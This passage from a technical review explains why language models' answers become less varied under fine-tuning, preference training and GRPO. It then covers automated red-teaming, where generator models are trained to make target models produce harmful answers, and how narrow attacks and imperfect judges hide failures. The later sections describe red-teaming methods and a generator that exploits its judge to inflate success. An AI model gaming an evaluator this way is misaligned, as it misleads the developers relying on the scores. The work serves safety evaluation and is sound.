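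The second half of that conclusion is weaker, because the sandwich metaphor for time took hold after only five to seven copies, less than 1% of the examples. SFT sets for commercial assistants can contain millions of examples, often written by a few models with shared habits, so a stock phrase could easily appear many more times. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because assistants converge on many prompts that never appear in their training data. This is a good argument that memorised answers aren't the full explanation, but the convergence could still come from a general style learned from the whole dataset.

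The food metaphors also made the model's favourite image for each topic less common on average, even though the model did not copy them. In the main runs, which trained only a small added set of parameters, the favourite image's average share fell from 39% to 32%. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's parameters, the average fell from about 43% to 26%, and the share fell on all five topics. For nostalgia, the share of photographs dropped from 79% to 32%. One unusual example per topic may therefore have made the model more varied without teaching it the example itself. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse SFT data might not directly solve the problem, but these results give some reason to try it.

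### Prompting a base model to act like an assistant

Fortier and colleagues also looked for the same favourites in base models with no fine-tuning. Besides the plain opening and the cheerful offer of help described earlier, they tried a prompt that first gave three well-known metaphors, such as "Love is a battlefield". With the offer of help, all three base models had clear favourites on at least some topics:

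| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a base model can become narrow without post-training, but weaker evidence that an assistant's particular habits come from its base model. The Olmo base model most often compared time to a thief, but the six answers that Fortier and colleagues print from later Olmo versions all compare it to a river. The Llama base model most often compared language to a bridge, but after SFT it compared language to a map.

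The base models' favourites also depended heavily on the prompt. After three familiar metaphors, Llama compared time to a river in 82% of answers. After three sensible but less familiar ones, that share fell to 27%, and 71% of answers were spread across 26 images other than a river or a thief, none of them dominant. The base model could be conventional or inventive, depending on the text it was continuing, and post-training may make the conventional mode the default. That would count as a large loss of diversity even if the base model could already produce every favourite.

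A base model may also have learned to imitate assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to converge because its training text included more assistant-style examples. In that case, some of the narrowness in a new base model could come from the post-training of older models.

### Where the accounts agree, and what would separate them

Both studies find that open-ended answers are already very similar after SFT, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. RLHF is therefore not the only cause, as the Conjecture researchers suspected in 2023. Preference training and reinforcement learning can still reduce diversity further, for mathematical reasons that a later section explains.

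The two explanations are compatible. A base model may have a narrow range of answers when it writes as an assistant and a wide range otherwise. SFT would then make the assistant's range the default, and the SFT data would determine how narrow it became. Neither study can show how much each cause contributes, because Fortier and colleagues tested only metaphors on five topics and fine-tuned only one base model, and Karouzos and colleagues compared finished models whose data differed in several ways.

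A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, giving each copy a set of answers that differed from the others only in how varied it was. If the data were the main cause, the copies trained on more varied answers should also give more varied answers to new prompts. If the base model's existing tendencies mattered more, all the copies should converge on similar answers. Researchers could also measure the diversity of the base model's answers in its assistant-like mode on a broad set of prompts, which would provide the baseline missing from Fortier and colleagues' comparison. Repeating this measurement on a base model whose training text predates chat assistants would show whether the narrowness comes from ordinary human writing.

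Some evidence counts against the strong claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a preference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life not covered in training. The models could be trained to favour either side, even when they had initially favoured the other. Because every example favoured the same side and both options were reasonable, this was easier to learn than comparing time to a sandwich. The training may also be closer to ordinary post-training, in which thousands of examples share the same outlook.

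*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests whether more data can restore lost diversity. It measures the chance that two answers from a model are the same and subtracts the same chance for the target population. If a model says "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10%, two of its answers match 82% of the time. If people split evenly between the two, their answers match 50% of the time, so the gap is 32 percentage points. In the experiments, fine-tuning on more examples from the target population brought the models closer to that population's level of variety. A gap that persisted regardless of the amount of data would have suggested that the narrowness is inherent.

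Neither result shows whether the missing answers have disappeared from a model or are only unlikely by default. Dierking and colleagues tested this by telling their models to answer from the side that training had not favoured. The models could do so at first but failed more often as training continued. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers matched the view it was asked to take. Fine-tuning it only to recognise the matching answer restored much of its ability to follow the instruction, but its default answers stayed mostly as narrow as before.

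## Why does training on preferences and rewards narrow a model's answers?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its answers earn a higher average reward. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The average reward is then

Σ π(y) r(y)

Suppose a reward model scores "time is a river" at 0.8 and "time is a thief" at 0.7. A model that gives each metaphor half the time averages 0.75, while one that always gives the river metaphor averages 0.8. Any use of the thief metaphor lowers the average, so a model maximises its average reward by always giving the same answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that neither wider exploration nor a more accurate reward would prevent it, because variety does not count towards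 the average.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference model, is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. A number β sets its weight, so training now maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The gain from adding probability to an answer must therefore be the same for every answer. That gain is r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

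π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

After training, the odds between two answers are their odds in the reference model multiplied by an exponential of the gap between their rewards. DPO uses the same formula, so it has the same optimum.

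| β | Equal start, A scores 0.1 more | A starts 9 to 1 ahead, equal rewards | A starts 9 to 1 ahead, B scores 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 3.3 to 1 for A |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 16 to 1 for B |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 3 × 10⁴² to 1 for B |

With a small β, a slight difference in reward almost entirely determines which answer the model gives. The last row uses a value of β that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as common. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a reward model's scores for two good metaphors differ by 0.1 only because of noise, a small β makes the model almost certain to choose the higher-scoring one.

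In the last column, B is rarer at the start but scores higher. The two answers become equally likely only when β is about 0.046. Above that value the model favours the familiar answer, and below it the higher-scoring one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with two good answers. They calculated that the preference should switch at a β of about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. A single β can balance one pair of answers, but different pairs usually need different values.

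### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They argue that the writing model cannot collapse onto a few answers because every answer keeps some probability at the optimum. In the formula for that optimum, each answer's reference probability is multiplied by an exponential, and both are positive.

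The proof by Juneja and colleagues does rule out a probability of exactly zero, but testers and survey researchers need the answer to appear in a sample of realistic size, and a positive probability can be too small for that. At odds of 148 to 1, a set of 50 samples has only a 29% chance of containing the rarer answer. At 10⁴³ to 1, nobody will ever see it. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

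GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same problem arises when an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable output, replaces the KL penalty, because differences in reward still have an exponential effect on the probabilities of answers.

Korbak and colleagues had used the same formula to explain why the KL penalty preserves a model's fluency and diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues use it to explain why diversity disappears. Both explanations can be right because the outcome depends on how large the reward gaps are compared with β. A penalty strong enough to keep many answers also keeps more bad ones, so developers who want high rewards have a reason to weaken it.

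Real training may also stop well before the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real chat requests, with a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. Diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording rose. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but not how far a particular run will move it.

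### When every correct answer earns the same reward

In maths and programming, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same as in the reference model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change those ratios. If SFT has made one correct method nine times as common as another, it remains nine times as common at the optimum.

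*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that in this case, infinitely many models are optimal without a KL penalty. A model that always gives the same correct proof scores as well as one that gives fifty different correct proofs. Even a small penalty leaves only one optimum. As β approaches zero, that optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which has the reference model's distribution of answers after the wrong ones are discarded.

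In one of Dymetman's examples, a reference model gives five answers with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three with probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. The effective number of answers falls from 4.8 to 2.9, but only because the filter removes the wrong answers. In theory, then, training with equal rewards should not reduce variety among correct answers.

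Training can narrow a model's answers even when it rewards them equally. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated this with several values of β and several random starting conditions. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

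That is more collapse than their formula predicts. With equal rewards, the starting model's preference for 1 should have stayed the same, and no run should have ended up producing only 2. The experiment is good evidence of collapse, but the extra narrowing must come from how training searches for the optimum, or from what the model can represent, rather than from the optimum itself.

Dymetman built a much smaller example to show how this can happen. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. Each token depends only on the previous one, so the model can't use the first token when it generates the last. It therefore can't reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences.

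At a β of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the model's limited memory. A model with this limit can keep at most three of the nine sequences if it makes no mistakes, which explains why six disappeared but not why the number then fell from three to one. Varying the first token and then copying it is just as accurate as always writing 000, and it stays closer to the reference model. It therefore scores higher on the training objective, so training must have become stuck at a worse solution.

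In a further test that supports this, Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the filtered model, but it still collapsed when trained with a very small β. The collapse was much less severe when training started from a model already trained with a larger β. Large language models have far more capacity than this toy model, so the example shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

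The penalty may also work differently in software than in theory. A model has too many possible answers for developers to compute the penalty exactly, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common ways of doing this push the model in a different direction from the true penalty. In one version, the push averages out to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect whatever its weight. The version commonly used in GRPO, the algorithm described below, is also biased. The paper's experiments concern accuracy and stability, so they don't show how much this bias reduces diversity.

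Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers often dropped the penalty entirely when training reasoning models, to help the models learn. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours a varied set of correct answers over a single one.

### Do raters favour familiar text?

Exact ties are less common in preference training, where raters usually have to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters then tend to choose the more familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that easily processed text seems truer and better.

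To model this, they treat the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = quality(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

The reference model's probability serves as a measure of how familiar the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum adds a factor of exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore proportional to

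π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Suppose two metaphors are equally good and the reference model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. Without the bias, the split stays at 60/40. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.0041, the split becomes roughly 92/8. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one sixth, except that it applies to whole answers and is trained into the model.

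The power applies to exact texts rather than ideas, which favors stock phrases. Suppose the 60% is ten differently worded river metaphors at 6% each, and the other 40% is a single fixed sentence about a thief. At a power of 6, the fixed sentence becomes thousands of times more likely than all ten river metaphors combined. An idea that people can express in many ways may therefore end up less likely than an initially rarer idea with one standard wording.

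Zhang and colleagues first looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then measured how likely each answer was under two large base models. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. When the likelihood gap was one standard deviation larger, the odds that raters would favour the likelier answer were 42% to 47% higher.

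They then tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparison did not hold quality constant, and better answers may also be more likely. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 rather than people made the judgments.

The HelpSteer result is fairly good evidence that the bias exists, although two answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity or completeness. The size of the bias is much less certain. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average is equivalent to an α of only about 0.003 for the total log-probability. The power would then be about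 1.03 with a β of 0.1, which would barely change a 60/40 split, but almost 4 with a β of 0.001.

The formula also assumes that the reference model is the one used to measure familiarity. In practice, the reference is usually the SFT model, but Zhang and colleagues used base models to measure familiarity. With different models, the bias would still favour familiar text, but its effect would no longer be a simple power of the reference model's probabilities. To test directly whether the bias narrows answers, researchers could train copies of a model on preference data with the familiarity effect removed to different degrees, then compare how varied the copies' answers are.

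### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58.

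If three of the successes use algebra and one uses geometry, all four still get +1.73. The geometric solution gets no bonus for being different, and algebra gets three times as much total reinforcement because it appeared three times. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare (one success in 16 attempts would score about +3.87), but that depends on how hard the problem is for the model, not on how unusual the solution is. If all 16 attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, so the group does nothing to restore a method that has disappeared.

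Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this process mathematically. They consider a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, trained on reward alone. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

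pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

When two correct answers have equal rewards, aᵢ and aⱼ are equal, so the likelier answer pulls further ahead, and its growing lead increases the difference again. Training can therefore favor one of the tied answers even though the objective has the same value however probability is divided among them.

The equation also shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a model starts with one correct answer at 30%, another at 20%, and a single wrong answer at 50%. The first makes up 60% of correct answers. That share rises to about 83% by the time the wrong answer falls to 1%, and to about 93% when the wrong answer reaches 0.1%. The change slows as accuracy improves, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink towards zero. Stopping training early would preserve some variety.

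Sinha and colleagues' derivation leaves out the KL penalty, although they present collapse as unavoidable even with one. When the penalty works as intended, it pulls the two correct answers back towards their original ratio. Their result applies most directly to training with no penalty or a very weak one.

In one experiment, a model was trained with GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. It put most of its probability on one region, even when training included an entropy bonus.

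Chance adds to the problem because each update uses a limited number of attempts. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, find that this biases training towards the kinds of answer that happen to appear in the sample. If a model has a 2% probability of using a particular correct method, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 attempts will use it. Training then encourages the correct methods that did appear, and the missing one becomes less likely relative to them. This could explain why a few of the "1 or 2" runs ended on the number that the starting model favoured less.

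### Which mechanisms apply to supervised fine-tuning?

SFT trains a model to give a high probability to each example answer. It has no reward, no β and no group of attempts, so reward gaps can't grow exponentially and common successes don't get extra reinforcement. Korbak and colleagues describe it as minimising a KL divergence measured from the training examples to the model. That divergence is smallest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the examples. If 60% of the examples compare time to a river and 40% to a thief, the best model makes those comparisons in the same proportions. A model that left out the thief would have a very high loss, because the loss for an example grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

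None of the mechanisms above can therefore explain the narrowing at the SFT stage, so the likely causes are the training examples and the base model's existing tendencies.

Preferences can still enter SFT through the choice of examples. Some methods sample several answers, keep those with high rewards and fine-tune the model on them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this filtering as approximating a distribution concentrated on high-reward answers. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a thief in 40%, and a reward model always scores the river slightly higher. Developers who sample four answers and keep the best will keep a thief answer only when all four samples use that comparison, which happens 2.6% of the time. SFT on the selected answers would teach the model a split of about 97/3.

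If the next stage uses this model as the reference and rewards both metaphors equally, the optimum keeps the 97/3 split. Strengthening the penalty does not restore the original 60/40 split.

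## What does automated red-teaming miss when its attacks resemble one another?

In automated red-teaming, one model (the generator) writes test inputs, or attacks, and another (the target) answers them. A judge, usually a third model, decides which answers are harmful. Developers often report the success rate, which is the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer. If the attacks resemble one another, the success rate is a poor measure of how many kinds of failure the target has.

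### Success rate and coverage

The success rate depends on the generator as well as the target. Suppose the generator writes attacks of kind i with probability gᵢ, and the target fails on that kind with probability fᵢ. Then

success rate = Σᵢ gᵢ fᵢ

A generator can raise its success rate without finding anything new by writing more of the attacks that already work. Suppose a target fails on 90% of attacks of one kind and on 20% of attacks of each of nine other kinds. A generator that uses all ten kinds equally succeeds 27% of the time, while one that uses only the first kind succeeds 90% of the time but reveals only one of the ten weaknesses.

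The narrow generator becomes more misleading once the developer fixes that weakness. Its success rate falls to zero, even though the target still fails on a fifth of attacks of the other nine kinds. The even generator's success rate would be 18%, so the developer would know that the target was still vulnerable.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Some testers therefore report coverage as well. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts how many of six threat categories produced a failure and measures how much each attack differs from known ones.

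The way testers count coverage can also hide gaps. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, sorts attacks into 9 risk categories and 12 strategies, which makes 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy, but in one of its two test settings they covered only a little over 65 combinations. A tester who checked categories and strategies separately would have found no gaps, even though around 40 combinations were still untested.

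### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a generator makes 3,000 independent attempts and the target never fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

This limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same generator in the same way. Suppose the target always fails on one type of attack, but the generator tries that type only once in 100,000 attempts on average. The chance that 3,000 attempts never include it is (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%. The tester would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of trying it at least once.

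After release, users may try that type of attack far more often. If it caused a failure in one of every 1,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day would have a thousand failures a day. The test result would still be correct, because the test didn't measure how often users would cause a failure.

When Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), they wrote that if no test causes harmful behaviour, the target is probably at low risk, with the qualification "on the distribution of tested cases". This conclusion also assumes that the judge catches every failure. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed judge can miss whole types of failure, in which case more attempts won't help find them.

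### An early report of repetition

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the test questions. A smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Without extra training, Gopher wrote half a million different questions, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply.

They then tried to make the questions more effective. Showing the generator examples of earlier successes raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied. Fine-tuning it on earlier successes raised the rate by a similar amount but reduced variety. Reinforcement learning had the largest effect. With the weakest KL penalty they tested, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but the generator was repeating one successful pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

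A stronger penalty gave a better balance between effectiveness and variety. At the strongest setting, the generated questions were about as effective and varied as those written by people paid to provoke the chatbot. They still could not replace human testers. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from generators trained with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models tend to find different failures.

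Overlap in wording between questions was the only measure of variety, but the repetition of one word in most of the questions is clear evidence that their range narrowed.

### Does the loss persist with newer training methods?

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found a similar problem at Microsoft when they trained a generator and a target in alternation, which they call co-training. The generator converged on a narrow set of approaches. The researchers tried two methods for keeping its token choices unpredictable. One increased the variety of attacks slightly but was hard to tune. The other left the main approach unchanged, so unpredictable wording does not guarantee different attacks.

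Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this loss with publicly available models and measured how it developed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B generated the attacks, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was the target. In each training round, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a judging model marked each attack as a success or failure, and GRPO updated the generator. After a second GRPO update, DPO trained the target to prefer a refusal to the harmful answers it had given.

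The generator's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a weak KL penalty and no bonus for an attack that differed from the others in its group.

To measure variety, Tava used 26 harmful requests kept out of training and had the generator write eight attacks for each. For each request b, d_b is the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings of its attacks. Attack diversity retention compares these distances before and after training:

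attack diversity retention = Σ_b d_b(after) / Σ_b d_b(before)

A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. Before the experiment, Tava chose 0.75, a loss of a quarter, as the threshold for a real reduction. In the second of three training runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60. A new set of attacks from the same generator gave 0.61, the figure in the table.

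| Rounds of training | Retention in runs 1, 2 and 3 | First attack succeeds in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

The right-hand column gives the share of the 26 requests for which the first attack worked against the original, untrained target. Using this fixed target kept the target's own training from affecting the results.

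Attack success rose sharply during training, while retention fell by more than a third. In all three runs, the share of requests for which at least one of the eight attacks worked rose from between 15% and 23% before training to 100% by the end. A developer who tracked only that share would have seen complete coverage and missed that the attacks on each request had become more alike.

Retention rose to 1.41 in one run and 1.66 in another before it declined, and it stayed below the threshold only late in training. A tester who checked only once, early in training, could have concluded that the training made the attacks more varied.

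Part of the decline comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, final retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. These estimates are less certain, with 95% intervals that extend above 0.75 but stay below 1. A loss of roughly 30% is therefore a more cautious estimate than the unadjusted figures.

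Retention is calculated from the mean pairwise distance between attacks, which Su and colleagues advise against as a diversity measure, so a value of 0.63 does not mean that 37% of the kinds of attack disappeared. Nobody sorted the attacks by hand to count the kinds. The share of near-duplicates rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%, so most of the change came from attacks that became more alike without becoming near-duplicates.

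All three runs used the same 26 requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing earlier results, which makes the reported uncertainty too small. A separate set of 208 test requests was not used. The agreement between the runs is good evidence that narrowing occurs in this set-up, but not of how large it would be elsewhere.

### What causes the narrowing?

The target's training could be responsible. As the target learns to refuse some attacks, fewer remain that work, and the generator might narrow to those. Tava tested this in a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), by repeating the co-training and running two variations, one with the target frozen and another with half the generator's learning rate. Training in this study is measured in iterations, or updates to the generator, and 24 iterations equal the first study's 12 rounds.

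| Version | Retention at 12 iterations | Retention at 24 iterations | Successful attacks at 12 | Successful attacks at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The generator's attacks became less diverse even against a frozen target, so a changing target is not necessary for the loss of diversity. Co-training the target delayed the loss but did not prevent it. After 24 iterations, the frozen and co-trained versions were about equally narrow. On a new set of attacks, their order reversed, with 0.562 for the frozen version and 0.516 for the co-trained one.

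Halving the learning rate also delayed the loss of diversity, but it made the generator learn more slowly. At 12 iterations the generator had kept nearly all its diversity, but only 16% of its attacks worked. When Tava compared the versions at similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, the slower generator had kept less diversity than the co-trained one.

Tava suspects that the attacks resemble one another because the reward depends only on success. In every iteration, successful attacks were already more alike than attacks overall, with an average distance between them that was 70% to 93% of the average for the full set. Attacks that resembled a success from the previous iteration were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Training that reinforces success would therefore favour attacks that were already similar, then produce the next attacks close to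 them.

The explanation fits the theory of reward-based training, but the study didn't test it directly. Every version used the same reward, and Tava did not measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. A direct test would also reward differences between attacks and check whether retention rose while attacks succeeded just as often.

The study also found losses of diversity that simpler measures would miss. In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of the co-trained generator's training attacks began with the same four words, but the overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same request hardly changed because the rest of the wording still varied. In one of the earlier runs, attacks of the same type became more alike, but a tester who counted only broad types would have reported more diversity because the attacks became more evenly divided among those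 types.

The comparison at 12 iterations is uncertain because each version was run only once. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. The co-trained run's retention of 0.891 at 12 iterations was also unusually high, since the three runs from the first study had retentions of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point. The average of all four is 0.76, which suggests that freezing the target lowered retention by closer to 0.27 than 0.40.

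The results also rely on one judge and one embedding model. If the judge tended to mark a certain style of answer as harmful, the generator could have learned to elicit that style instead of finding a weakness in the target. Each update to the target was small, and stronger training might have forced the generator to keep changing its attacks. Both studies covered only single-message attacks, so they do not show what would happen in longer conversations.

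### Do successful attacks have to be less varied?

Attack success and variety can rise together. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the more successful of its trained generators also produced more varied successful attacks. Successful attacks from an untrained generator were still slightly more varied than those from the best trained generators. Tava's co-trained generator had a similar phase early on, after eight iterations. For 92% of requests, at least one of its eight attacks worked, and its retention was 1.105.

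An untrained generator may fail mainly because it hasn't learned to write usable attacks. Training can first teach it several kinds of successful attack, then narrow its output to the most reliable kind. A developer might be able to stop training before that narrowing, but only by measuring the variety of attacks throughout.

Methods that don't train the generator also differ widely in diversity. *OpenRT* (2026) compares many of them on the same diversity scale. One method with a low diversity score (0.174) succeeded 97.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while another in the high-diversity group succeeded 11% of the time. *OpenRT* recommends using varied methods to discover weaknesses and narrower methods to test known ones.

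### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the generator for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. Curiosity-driven red-teaming does this by adding rewards for new wording and new meaning to the reward for success. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with the reward for new meaning, which is based on an attack's average similarity to all earlier attacks. As the history grows, each new attack changes the average less, so the generator can keep repeating one unusual attack and still earn the reward.

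Averaging an attack's similarity over the whole history can hide repetition. Suppose the history contains 16 copies of an attack and 1,000 other attacks that each have a similarity of 0.1 to it. If the generator produces the attack again, its average similarity to the history is only 0.114, so it still looks new. DiveR-CT compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Here those are the 16 copies, so the average similarity is 1 and the novelty reward disappears.

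DiveR-CT also relaxes the target for success. Ordinary training favours an attack with a harmfulness score of 0.96 over one that scores 0.83, even though the judge's scores are not precise enough for the difference to matter much. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the generator to reach a chosen average score, then seek as much novelty as possible. In simplified form, the objective is

novelty + λ × (average harmfulness − chosen level)

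Training automatically raises the weight λ when the average falls below the chosen level, so that success matters more. It lowers λ when the average exceeds that level, which leaves the generator freer to explore.

The methods were compared at similar success rates so that a weak generator would not look better just because its attacks are varied. The diversity scores below cover only successful attacks, and the Vendi scores are on a reduced scale.

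| Training | Success rate | Mean distance in meaning | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 88.5% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69.2% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven | 44.4% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Most of the gain in mean distance comes from using any novelty reward. At the highest success rate, DiveR-CT's mean distance is only 0.018 above the curiosity-driven method's, but its Vendi score is 45% higher. Both methods' success rates are less than two percentage points below that of the generator trained only for success, whose successful attacks are almost identical in meaning.

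The relaxed target also helped DiveR-CT keep more of its success when Zhao and colleagues scored the attacks with a second judge not used in training. The generator trained only for success did much worse under the second judge, because some of its apparent success had come from exploiting the first.

A novelty reward depends on the distance measure used to compare attacks. A generator can earn the reward by changing the topic or adding irrelevant text while exploiting the same weakness in the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead, which would require a reliable way to recognise them.

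### Keeping an archive of different attacks

Quality-diversity methods search for attacks that are each effective and differ from one another in chosen ways. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues) uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination.

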